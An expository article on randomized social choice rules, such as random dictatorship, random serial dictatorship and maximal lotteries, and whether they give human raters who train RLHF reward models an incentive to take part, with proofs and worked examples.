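# Randomized voting rules for reward models and the raters' incentive to take part

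## What does it mean to pool raters' preferences with a randomized rule?

A randomized voting rule takes a group's rankings of the options and gives each option a probability of being chosen, whereas an ordinary voting rule picks a winner. The simplest, random dictatorship, draws one voter at random and adopts her favourite. Athenians filled public offices by lot, and economists have studied randomized rules formally since the 1970s, partly because chance can be fair when no fixed choice is. If two people want opposite things, any rule that names a winner sides with one of them, while a coin flip gives each an equal chance.

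Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have to combine opinions. They ask people, called raters, to compare the model's responses, and they train the model on the answers. Raters often disagree, but the developer wants one model. A language model already draws its responses at random, so a voting rule that outputs probabilities seems like a natural fit. Some randomized rules also offer an unusual guarantee that no voter ever has cause to regret voting. How much that guarantee could matter to a rater depends first on how the developer uses her judgments to train the model.

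### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from raters and fit a reward model, a learned function that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well.

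The middle step rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r(x, y) for a response's score. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ is then

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of about 0.85 means that y₁ wins 70 comparisons in 100. To fit the scores, developers minimize the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all recorded comparisons, with y⁺ the response the rater chose and y⁻ the one she passed over. In practice r is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, which lets it score responses that no rater ever saw.

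The last step trains the policy, which is the field's name for the model's probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt. An optimizer that pursued the score alone would soon find text that exploits the reward model's errors. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting from the reference policy π₀, the model as it stood before this training. They choose π to maximize

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

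The expectation is over prompts and responses drawn from π. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets the weight of this penalty.

This problem has an exact solution if one ignores the limits of real neural networks:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

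with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. For a single prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π at all, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π*. So the ideal policy takes each response's old probability, multiplies it by the exponential of its scaled reward, and rescales. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, runs this formula backwards and fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

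Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and 70 of 100 raters prefer the first. The fitted gap between their scores is 0.85. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the first response 70% of the time, which happens to match the split among the raters. With β = 0.1, it gives that response 99.98% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that a small gap in scores can move a lot of probability when the penalty is weak. (They put 1/β in front of the penalty, so their β is the reciprocal of Lambert's.) A trained policy is already a lottery over responses, but its odds come from the scores, the reference policy and an engineer's choice of β, and nobody chose those odds to treat the 100 raters fairly.

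RLHF is now one of three components of a model's post-training, according to Lambert, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert assigns RLHF mainly the matters of style and subtle preference that are hard to specify. AI systems also supply some of the comparisons, though the leading developers do not publish what share. Voting theory is relevant to the comparisons that people still make, and to questions on which two competent people can prefer different responses from the same pair.

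### Fitting one score to people who disagree

A response can win seventy of a hundred comparisons because similar raters each waver between it and the alternative, or because seventy raters firmly prefer it and thirty firmly prefer the other. The Bradley-Terry fit is the same in both cases. The score estimates something the raters share in the first case, but in the second it is used to settle a disagreement between them, and how much the thirty lose depends on β.

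With three responses, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of the raters rank the responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the last third c, a, b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because a would have to score above b, b above c, and c above a. If developers sample all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three responses equal scores. By the closed form, the policy then keeps the relative odds it gave them before training, even though every rater had a definite ranking.

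Halpern and colleagues describe reward modelling among people who truly disagree as preference aggregation, in which the loss function determines whose judgment prevails. The implied rule is close to one that Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. No vote is needed. Many pairs have only one rater each, and fitting the model to all the pairs together pools the raters' preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats disagreement as a possible sign of ambiguity or differing values as well as error, and states that aggregation "determines which interpretations remain visible" to the system that learns from them.

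Whether the result counts as a vote depends on the raters' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so disagreement is noise and the designers may overrule anyone. They may provide evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a response is true, or about what their community thinks. Or they may hold authority, as a sort of "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer because of who the members are. Pooling is measurement in the first role, and in the second when the evidence is about facts. It becomes something like an election in the third, where Coyne thinks choosing the rule requires a moral argument about fairness and legitimacy.

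Coyne's distinction also limits where the voting theory applies. A theorem that a rater is "better off" under one rule than another applies only if her ranking expresses what she wants from the model. A rater who follows a company's guidelines may rank a refusal above an answer she would have found more useful herself, and she then gains nothing from a rule that respects her ranking.

Some rankings may not express a stable preference, although voting theorists generally take each voter's ranking as given. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three implicit assumptions in the pipeline: that each person has a preference about a response, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when people differ. They question the first two, drawing on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no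 opinion on. In their experiments on two datasets of rater judgments, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They accept that raters probably hold stable preferences where one response is plainly better. But pooling matters most for contested, value-laden comparisons, where a rater's answer might change from one month to the next.

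### Rankings, lotteries and stochastic dominance

Consider a single prompt with a finite set of candidate responses a, b, c and so on. A profile is the list of all raters' rankings of these responses. A lottery is a probability distribution over the responses. For example, ½a + ½b is an even chance of a or b. A randomized rule, also called a social decision scheme, assigns a lottery to every profile, for any number of raters.

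Developers never have a profile in this sense. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare voting with RLHF. Voters usually rank every candidate on a short, fixed list, while each rater sees only a few pairs from a practically infinite space of possible texts, with no guarantee about which raters judge which pairs. An election picks a winner, whereas RLHF has to produce a function that scores texts nobody has seen yet. Dai and Fleisig conclude that some of the classical standards need restating before they apply and that others may not apply at all. The definitions below are therefore exact for the idealized case of one prompt with complete rankings, and applying any of them to a real reward model takes further work.

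We can't always tell which of two lotteries a rater prefers from her ranking alone. If she ranks a first, b second and c third, she might prefer either b for certain or a two-thirds chance of a with a one-third chance of c. Her preference depends on how close she considers b to a, which we can't tell from the ranking. Theorists therefore usually use a comparison that holds however close b is to a. One lottery stochastically dominates another for a rater if, for every response x, it is at least as likely to select a response she ranks at least as high as x. It dominates strictly if it is also more likely to do so for at least one x.

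For the rater who ranks a first, b second and c third, the lottery ⅔a + ⅓c strictly dominates ⅓a + ⅓b + ⅓c because it gives her a higher chance of her first choice (2/3 against 1/3) and the same chance of her first or second (2/3 in both). Compared with b for certain, the same lottery gives her a higher chance of her first choice (2/3 against 0) but a lower chance of her first or second (2/3 against 1), so neither dominates the other. Many pairs of lotteries are incomparable in this way.

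Stochastic dominance has a second description in terms of utility. Call a utility function compatible if it gives higher numbers to responses the rater ranks higher. One lottery dominates another exactly when it gives at least as much expected utility under every compatible utility function. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, include a short proof. Number the responses x₁ to xₘ from best to worst, and let D(j) be the probability that lottery p yields one of the top j responses minus the probability that q does. Rearranging the sums gives

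u(p) − u(q) = Σ (u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₊₁)) · D(j), for j from 1 to m − 1.

There is no term for j = m, because both lotteries are certain to yield one of the m responses. The utility differences are never negative, because the responses are numbered from best to worst. If p dominates q, no D(j) is negative either, so p gives at least as much expected utility as q. Conversely, if some D(j) is negative, p gives less expected utility than q under a compatible utility function that is close to 1 on the top j responses and close to 0 on the rest.

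A claim of dominance is therefore strong. It holds no matter how much a rater prefers her first choice to her second.

### Three standards of efficiency

The weakest standard, unanimity, requires the rule to give a response probability one if every rater ranks it first. The next, ex post efficiency, requires the rule to give a response probability zero if another available response is better for at least one rater and worse for none, so a model that obeys the rule never produces that response.

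SD-efficiency applies the same idea to whole lotteries. A lottery is SD-efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for every rater, by stochastic dominance, and strictly better for at least one. SD-efficiency implies ex post efficiency, because moving probability from a dominated response to the one that dominates it improves the lottery. Ex post efficiency implies unanimity, because a response that everyone ranks first dominates all the others.

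The gap between the upper two standards is easy to miss. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice*, illustrate it with four raters and four responses:

| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | b | d |
| 2 | b | d | a | c |
| 3 | a | d | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a | d |

No response dominates another. Three of the four raters prefer a to c, for instance, but rater 4 does not, and every other pair divides them too. So the uniform lottery, which gives each response a quarter, is ex post efficient. Now compare it with an even chance of a or b. Each rater has a and b in first and third place, in one order or the other, and c and d in second and fourth. The comparison is thus the same for all four:

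| Probability of getting | Uniform lottery | ½a + ½b |
|---|---|---|
| her first choice | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| her second choice or better | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| her third choice or better | 3/4 | 1 |

All four raters strictly prefer the even chance of a or b to the uniform lottery, whatever their utilities, because it replaces each rater's second choice with her first and her fourth with her third. Comparing responses one pair at a time would not reveal this improvement, because replacing c with a hurts rater 4 and replacing c with b hurts rater 1. The improvement requires dropping c and d together. Random dictatorship produces the better lottery here because two raters have a as their favourite and two have b. A developer who checked only that the model never gives a dominated answer would have accepted the uniform lottery.

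### Honest ballots and missing ballots

A rule is strategyproof if no rater gains by reporting a false ranking. Suppose the response with the most first places wins and a coin flip breaks ties. Four raters favour a, four favour b, and a ninth ranks c first, a second and b third. If she votes honestly, a coin flip decides between a and b, but if she puts a first, a is certain to win. Under random dictatorship, her ballot matters only if she is the rater drawn, and then her first choice wins, so putting a above c could only hurt her.

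Because some lotteries are incomparable, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) distinguishes two grades of strategyproofness. The plain grade requires only that no lie yields a lottery that strictly dominates the one from the honest ballot. The strong grade requires the honest ballot to yield a lottery at least as good as any lie would, so lying can't raise a rater's expected utility under any utility function compatible with their preferences. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues call a rule strategyproof when it meets the plain grade, but *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) uses the same word for the strong one.

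A voter can also manipulate some voting rules by not voting. Fishburn and Brams noticed in 1983 that this can get the voter a better result, and they named it the no-show paradox. Consider a rule that repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. If responses tie, the one earlier in the alphabet stays. Two raters rank a, b, c, three rank b, c, a, and four rank c, a, b. The rule eliminates a, whose two ballots pass to b, and b beats c by five to four. If a tenth rater joins with the ranking a, b, c, then a and b tie, and the rule eliminates b instead. The three ballots for b pass to c, which beats a by seven to three, so her vote changes the winner from her second choice to her last. Moulin showed in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, the paradox also occurs under every deterministic rule that always elects a Condorcet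 winner when there is one, meaning a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others.

Brandl and colleagues extended the idea to lotteries by defining three grades of participation. Each compares the lottery that results if a given rater votes with the one that results if that rater abstains.

- **SD-participation** (the plain grade): by leaving, a rater never obtains a strictly dominating lottery. The elimination rule above fails even this.
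- **Strong SD-participation**: by joining, she always obtains a lottery at least as good as the one without her. Take the rule that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and the uniform lottery otherwise. It satisfies the plain grade but not this one: if a single rater with the ranking b, c, a is joined by a second with a, b, c, the outcome moves from b for certain to a third each, which the newcomer may or may not welcome.
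- **Very strong SD-participation**: joining also makes her strictly better off, unless her favourite was certain already. A rule that ignores all ballots and always returns the uniform lottery is strong but not very strong. Under random dictatorship, a fifth rater whose favourite is also the favourite of two of the other four raises its probability from 1/2 to 3/5.

No sensible deterministic rule can reach the third grade, because one more ballot in a lopsided election doesn't change the result. Political scientists call this the paradox of voting. Under a randomized rule, every ballot can change the probabilities of the outcomes, if only slightly.

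Each grade has a group version, which compares the lottery with and without a set of raters. The plain group version requires that no set of raters can make every member strictly better off by leaving together. Random serial dictatorship, which extends random dictatorship to rankings with ties, fails it. That rule draws the raters in random order, and each in turn narrows the remaining responses to her favourites among them. In an example from the same paper, rater 1 likes a and d equally, then b, then c, and rater 2 likes b and c equally, then a, then d. Two other raters also have ties. With all four present, the rule gives a and b a probability of one third each, and c and d one sixth each. If raters 1 and 2 leave together, it gives a and b one half each. Each of them still has an even chance of a top choice but no longer risks getting their worst response, although neither would have gained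 by leaving alone.

No rule that respects unanimity and treats raters alike and responses alike can satisfy the strong group version. Raters who join together may disagree, and a rater who joins with three opponents will usually see the outcome move against her. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) gives a more workable standard. Each member's gain is the probability that she prefers a draw from the lottery with the group to a draw from the lottery without it, minus the probability of the reverse. The gains must sum to at least zero across the group, so one member may lose if the others gain enough. Any rule that meets this standard also meets the plain group version.

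Neither participation nor strategyproofness implies the other. Brandl and colleagues give two reasons to think abstention is a more serious threat than lying. Finding a profitable lie can be computationally hard, while deciding whether to abstain only requires running the rule twice. And people who would not lie on a ballot may see nothing wrong with abstaining. Both reasons apply only loosely to raters. A rater seldom knows what the others have said, so she usually cannot run the rule at all. The moral reason applies better, because a rater who gives a false label violates her instructions, while one who declines a batch of work does not.

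### Two senses of taking part

Every definition of participation above compares the lottery when a voter casts a ballot with the lottery when she doesn't. The definitions assume that she already has a ranking, that she cares about the outcome, and that her ballot disappears if she leaves. If a rule satisfies strong SD-participation, casting a ballot never hurts the voter. The theory guarantees nothing beyond this result about responses.

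A developer who worries about keeping raters is thinking about employment. According to Lambert, most of the comparisons behind the popular models come from professional workforces. He describes vendors delivering data in weekly batches and says a contract of around $500,000 is a small one. For the developer, participation means that raters keep accepting work. Their reasons for stopping, such as pay, mostly can't be expressed in a ranking of responses. The theory also measures a rater's gain from taking part against the lottery that would result without her ballot. That lottery never occurs when a rater quits, because the labels she has already provided stay in the dataset.

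Either sense can hold without the other. Raters may work for years under a rule that suffers from the no-show paradox, because no rater sees the outcome her absence would have produced. A rule may also satisfy the strongest grade and still fail to keep any raters. Brandl and colleagues introduced that grade because voting takes effort, and they describe the incentive it provides as "potentially very small". With 10,000 raters already present, joining under random dictatorship raises the probability of a rater's favourite response by at most 1 in 10,001, in a model she may never use. That shift would keep her at work only if she wanted the model to answer her way, knew that her labels moved it, and cared enough for so small a change to be worth an hour of her time.

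## Which rule gives every rater a strict reason to take part?

Random dictatorship gives every rater a strict reason to take part, as long as no rater ranks two responses equal. Under that rule, the probability of choosing a response is the share of raters who rank it first. It is also the only rule that satisfies the strong form of strategyproofness among those that treat raters alike and never pick a dominated response. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* cites this result as a 1977 theorem of Gibbard's. Such guarantees are harder to obtain with ties, which are likely in practice because two responses from the same model can be nearly identical.

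### Random dictatorship without ties

Suppose n raters have produced the lottery p, and another rater joins whose favourite is x. The rule now draws one of the earlier raters with probability n/(n + 1) and the newcomer otherwise. The new lottery is

(n · p + x)/(n + 1),

where x stands for getting that response for certain. Let P be the probability, before she joined, of getting one of her top k responses. Afterwards it is

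(nP + 1)/(n + 1) = P + (1 − P)/(n + 1),

which is never lower than P. For k = 1 it is strictly higher, unless her favourite was certain already. So the new lottery strictly dominates the old one for her whenever any improvement is possible, which is what very strong SD-participation requires.

The rule is also SD-efficient. If a lottery q is at least as good as p for every rater, then q must give each rater's favourite at least as much probability as p does. But p gives probability only to favourites, so these probabilities already add up to one, and q can't raise one of them without lowering another. Hence q equals p, and no lottery dominates p.

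Similar counting shows that the members of a group can't all gain by leaving together. Let F be the set of the leavers' favourites. If some remaining rater has a favourite outside F, the departure lowers the total probability of F, because every leaver's ballot counted towards it. At least one response in F then becomes less likely, and a leaver whose favourite it was is not better off. If all the remaining raters have favourites in F, the total probability of F is one before and after the departure, so either the lottery stays the same or some leaver's favourite becomes less likely.

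These proofs are short because random dictatorship uses only each rater's first choice, but ignoring the lower ranks also means it can miss a good compromise. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives an example with five raters. Three rank the responses a, b, c, one ranks them b, a, c, and one ranks them c, a, b. Every rater ranks a first or second and a majority ranks it first, yet random dictatorship picks it only 60% of the time.

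This doesn't violate SD-efficiency, because the fourth and fifth raters would each lose some chance of their favourite if a became certain. It is a fault under a different comparison, in which a rater prefers one lottery to another if a draw from the first is more likely to beat a draw from the second, in her ranking, than to lose to it. The fourth rater is then indifferent between a for certain and the random dictatorship, which has a one in five chance of giving her something better than a and the same chance of giving her something worse. The fifth is indifferent for the same reason, and the other three strictly prefer a.

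Brandt and colleagues prove that when there are at least four responses, no rule that treats raters alike and responses alike can both reward every rater for joining and be efficient under this comparison. Their proof starts with ten raters. Six rank a first, and each puts b, c and d below it in a different one of the six possible orders. Two rank b first and a second, and disagree on the order of c and d. The last two rank c first and a second, and disagree on the order of b and d.

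1. Responses b and c have symmetric positions, so the rule must give them equal probability. Everyone prefers a to d. Any such lottery other than a for certain is then worse than a for the first six raters and no better for the other four, so efficiency makes a certain.
2. An eleventh rater joins with the ranking d, a, b, c. She must strictly gain, so the new lottery must give d more probability than b and c together.
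3. A twelfth joins with d, a, c, b. Now b, c and d are all symmetric. If each had a positive probability, every rater would prefer a for certain, since those who don't rank a first would have two chances of something worse for each chance of something better. So a is certain again.

The twelfth rater is worse off for having voted, because she preferred the lottery that favoured d. Brandt and colleagues construct a rule that meets both standards when there are only three responses. With four or more, any rule under which casting a ballot always benefits the rater must sometimes fail to select a compromise of this kind.

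### What ties break

The obvious way to handle ties is to split a rater's share equally among her favourites. Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, calls this proportional plurality. A rater still gains by joining, by the same calculation as before, but the rule can pick dominated responses. If one rater likes a and b equally and another prefers a to b, the rule gives b a quarter of the probability, although neither rater prefers b to a.

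Random serial dictatorship avoids this by having each rater in turn narrow down the remaining responses, so that other raters break the ties. If several responses remain at the end, all the raters are indifferent among them, and the rule picks one at random. A dominated response is never chosen. If no rater finds y worse than x and at least one rater finds y better, y remains whenever x does, so x is eliminated by the end of that rater's turn.

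Brandl and colleagues proved that the rule also has very strong SD-participation. One way to see this is to insert a new rater anywhere in an order of the others. On her turn, she faces some set of responses and keeps the ones she ranks highest. Without her, the result would have come from that same set, so she never does worse by taking part. When she comes first, she always gets one of her overall favourites, so she strictly gains unless the others would have given her one anyway.

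SD-efficiency does not survive. The previous section described an example in which two of four raters gain by leaving random serial dictatorship together. The full ballots show that the rule was already failing all four raters:

| Rater | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and d | b | c |
| 2 | b and c | a | d |
| 3 | a and c | b | d |
| 4 | b and d | a | c |

Suppose the rule draws rater 1 first, which leaves a and d. Whoever is drawn next decides the outcome. Raters 2 and 3 would pick a and rater 4 would pick d, so a wins with probability 2/3 and d with probability 1/3. The other three starts work the same way, and averaging over all four gives ⅓a + ⅓b + ⅙c + ⅙d. All four raters strictly prefer ½a + ½b, because it keeps each rater's 1/2 chance of a favourite and removes the 1/6 chance of her last choice.

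The rule also produces that lottery when raters 1 and 2 leave. Their departure helps the two remaining raters as much as it helps raters 1 and 2. Rater 4 picks d over a only because she comes right after rater 1, which cannot happen when rater 1 is absent.

This weakness depends on the outcome being shared. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2017), in *Random Assignment with Optional Participation*, studied the same rule as a way to assign one object to each person, where each person cares only about her own. In that setting, no member of a group is ever worse off if the whole group joins. But raters who train a single model are, like voters, choosing one outcome that affects them all.

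The exact probabilities of random serial dictatorship are also hard to compute. The problem is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Drawing a single outcome is easy, since it takes only one shuffle of the raters. The difficulty affects anyone who needs the probabilities themselves, for example to publish them or to divide time or money in proportion to them.

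### Faster rules and mixtures

Aziz showed that the maximal recursive rule, which he had introduced in 2013, has very strong SD-participation and runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows only moderately with the numbers of raters and responses. Each rater gives one point to whichever of her favourites are also favourites of the most raters, splitting it if several qualify. The points determine the first-round probabilities. The rule then takes the smallest groups of responses formed by overlapping the raters' sets of favourites, and redistributes each group's probability within the group in the same way. It stops in a group when every rater is indifferent among its members. A newcomer's ballot can only move probability towards the responses she likes best in each group, so she gains at every stage where anything changes.

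The maximal recursive rule never picks a dominated response, but it isn't SD-efficient. On the four ballots above, each response is a favourite of exactly two raters, so every rater splits her point evenly between her favourites and each response is chosen with probability 1/4. All four raters would do better under random serial dictatorship.

*Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah, 2018) proposes a rule that handles this case well. Each of n raters gives 1/n of the probability to whichever of her favourites ranks best across all raters. Responses are compared by how many raters place them in their top group, then, if those counts tie, by how many place them in their second group, and so on. On the four ballots, a and b each have two first places and two seconds, while c and d each have two firsts and two thirds. Raters 1 and 3 therefore choose a, raters 2 and 4 choose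 b, and the result is ½a + ½b.

A newcomer benefits from joining because the higher she ranks a response, the more her ballot improves its record. No other rater switches to a response she likes less. The others' combined share shrinks by 1/n, which becomes the newcomer's share.

Small changes to the rule can destroy this property. Suppose each rater instead splits her share equally among all her undominated favourites. Ten raters like a, b and c equally, one ranks them c, b, a, and one ranks them a, c, b. Nobody prefers b to c, so b is dominated and gets nothing, while a gets half of the probability. Now a thirteenth rater joins with the ranking a, b, c. Because she prefers b to c, b is no longer dominated, and the ten indifferent raters each give it a third of their share. The probability of a, her favourite, falls from 50% to about 41%.

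Rank Maximal Equal Contribution is still not SD-efficient, because raters choose among their favourites separately. In a ten-rater example from the same paper, each rater only likes or dislikes each response. Four like only d, two like c and d, two like b and d, one likes a and b, and one likes a and c. The last two raters each pick the more popular of their two options, b and c respectively, and the rule returns 80% d, 10% b and 10% c. Both of them like a, so putting 10% on a instead of 10% each on b and c would give each of them the same chance of a response they like. The other 10% could then go to d, and the resulting lottery of 90% d and 10% a would be better for the four who like only d and no worse for anyone else.

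Such cases were rare in simulations. Aziz and colleagues generated 10,000 random profiles for every combination of four to eight raters and four to eight responses, and their rule's lottery was SD-efficient in at least 9,996 profiles for each combination. For random serial dictatorship, the lowest count was 991 out of 1,000. They also prove that whenever random serial dictatorship gives an SD-efficient lottery, their rule does too. The simulations made every ranking equally likely, however, and the counts might differ among people whose opinions cluster.

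Mixing two rules can also give every rater a strict reason to take part. With a small probability, the mixture uses a rule with very strong SD-participation, such as random serial dictatorship. Otherwise it uses a rule with strong SD-participation, such as a uniform choice among the responses with the highest Borda score. Joining strictly helps under the first rule and never hurts under the second, so it strictly helps under the mixture. If neither rule picks dominated responses, the mixture doesn't either.

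The guaranteed incentive can become very small this way. If the mixture uses random serial dictatorship 1% of the time, that part contributes only a hundredth of its usual incentive. Hofbauer (2019), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, points out that moving weight away from random serial dictatorship makes the violations of SD-efficiency smaller but not less frequent. Whether a lottery is SD-efficient depends only on which responses have a positive probability, and even a 1% share gives a positive probability to the responses that cause the violations.

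### Why majority counts are not enough

All the rules above with very strong participation use more than the net result of each head-to-head contest. A rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest can't have very strong participation. Suppose there are two responses, a and b, and raters 1 and 2 prefer a while rater 3 prefers b. The majority prefers a whether rater 1 votes alone, raters 1 and 2 vote, or all three vote, so the lottery is the same each time. Rater 3 therefore gains nothing by joining the other two, which very strong participation allows only if b was already certain. But if b was certain, rater 2 had room to gain by joining rater 1 and didn't, which violates very strong participation.

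Pairwise rules also use the size of each majority, but those that respect unanimity don't give every rater a strict reason to take part. Suppose raters 1 and 2 rank a first and rater 3 ranks it last. If only rater 1 votes, unanimity makes a certain, and the margin for a is one. If all three vote, the margin is again one, and the rule uses only net margins, not the number of voters, so a is still certain. Unanimity also makes a certain if only raters 1 and 2 vote, so rater 3's ballot changes nothing, even though she gets her last choice. Random dictatorship would give her a one-in-three chance of deciding the outcome.

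Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner fail too, because one extra ballot can't change the result when that winner leads every other alternative by at least two votes. Very strong participation also conflicts with the requirement that every rater find the lottery at least as good as a uniform draw. If one rater ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a, only the uniform lottery meets that requirement for both. The same is true after a third rater joins with the ranking a, b, c, so the lottery doesn't change and she gains nothing by taking part.

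Brandl and colleagues made a table in 2015 of which combinations are possible. The version below gives the highest standard of efficiency each kind of rule can reach when ties are allowed, and includes one correction by Hofbauer.

| Participation | Rules that see only majority winners | Pairwise rules | Any rule that treats raters and responses alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | impossible | not even unanimity; open whether any such rule exists | ex post efficiency; SD-efficiency open |
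| Strong | not even unanimity | SD-efficiency | SD-efficiency |
| Plain | unanimity | SD-efficiency | SD-efficiency |

In the column for majority winners, the limits in the lower two rows hold when there are four or more responses. The correction concerns pairwise rules with very strong participation. The 2015 paper proposed such a rule, which gives every response a positive probability, with weights that grow exponentially with its margins. Hofbauer reports that the rule achieves very strong participation only with up to three responses, and that with four or more it doesn't achieve even strong participation.

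A developer who can accept the strong grade therefore loses no efficiency and can work from net counts. A strict incentive requires a more detailed record of what each rater said, and may also reduce efficiency when there are ties.

### The question left open

The main question Brandl and colleagues left open is whether a rule can satisfy both SD-efficiency and very strong SD-participation when raters may rank responses equal. Aziz raised it again in 2016, and Hofbauer's thesis still listed it as open in 2019. The 2022 results of Brandt and colleagues cover only strict rankings, where random dictatorship already satisfies both properties. No later work appears to have settled the case with ties.

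Such a rule exists for the simplest ballots with ties, where raters only like or dislike each response, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies these ballots and defines a rater's welfare as her chance of getting a response she likes. The Nash rule picks the lottery that maximizes the product of these chances over all raters. It is efficient, because a lottery that raised one rater's chance and lowered nobody's would have a larger product. On the ten ballots above, it returns 80% d and 20% a, which gives the last two raters twice the chance they have under Rank Maximal Equal Contribution.

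It also rewards every newcomer who isn't already certain of a response she likes. Suppose her chance did not rise when she joined. Then the old lottery would do at least as well as the new one on the product that includes her, because it is the best for the others and no worse for her. Yet it is possible to improve on the old lottery. Move a little probability to a response she likes from one she dislikes, choosing two that both had positive probability. The others' product was at its maximum, so a small shift barely changes it, while her own chance rises in proportion to the shift. (If she had no chance at all before, the product including her was zero, and any lottery that gives everyone some chance beats it.)

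Efficiency alone does not give every rater a strict reason to take part. The egalitarian rule is efficient on the same ballots. It first makes the worst-off rater's chance as high as possible, then the next worst-off rater's, and so on. If one rater likes only a and another likes only b, the rule gives each response a probability of one half, and a third rater who likes only a changes nothing by joining. Aziz and colleagues point out that any rater with an exact double among the voters can abstain without affecting the result, although Hofbauer lists this rule among those with very strong participation.

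## What do maximal lotteries promise raters who might leave, alone or together?

A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average in a majority vote. If a rule always returns one, no group of raters can leave together and all be better off. Random dictatorship has the same guarantee and also rewards every newcomer, which maximal lotteries do not. But random dictatorship needs rankings without ties, and it can miss a response that most raters would accept. Maximal lotteries have neither problem, and one method of training language models already approximates them.

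### A game on majority margins

Write g(x, y) for the number of raters who prefer response x to response y, minus the number who prefer y to x. To compare two lotteries p and q, draw a response from each and take the expected margin:

g(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · g(x, y), summed over all pairs x, y.

A lottery p is maximal if g(p, q) is at least zero for every lottery q. Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Fishburn studied it in 1984.

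Such a lottery always exists, which can be shown with a two-player game. The first player secretly picks a response x and the second picks y. The second then pays the first the margin g(x, y), or the first pays the second if the margin is negative. The players are in identical positions, so neither can guarantee herself an average payoff above zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that each can guarantee an average of exactly zero by picking at random with the right odds, and those odds are a maximal lottery. A linear program can compute them. Halpern and colleagues note that the lottery is unique except in special cases of tied margins. They also find the rule optimal by one measure of lost welfare.

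If one response beats every other by a majority, the only optimal strategy is to pick it every time, so the rule always elects a Condorcet winner. In the five-rater example from the previous section, it always picks the compromise that random dictatorship sometimes misses. With only two responses, it always picks the majority's choice, which leaves the minority no chance of getting theirs.

The rule uses chance when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three raters rank the responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The margins are then the payoffs of rock, paper, scissors:

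| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| b | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| c | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A lottery p scores p(a) − p(c) against an opponent who always picks b, p(c) − p(b) against one who always picks a, and p(b) − p(a) against one who always picks c. None of these scores may be negative, so p(a) ≥ p(c) ≥ p(b) ≥ p(a), which means all three probabilities equal 1/3.

Brandl and colleagues use this example to show what happens when the first rater leaves. The other two both prefer c to a and disagree about everything else, so every lottery between b and c is now maximal. Say the rule gives b probability λ. The first rater has lost any chance of a, her favourite. If λ is at most 2/3, the lottery with her vote dominates the one without it. If λ is higher, the two are incomparable, because leaving also makes her less likely to get c, her last choice. Either way, leaving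 doesn't get her a lottery that dominates the one with her vote.

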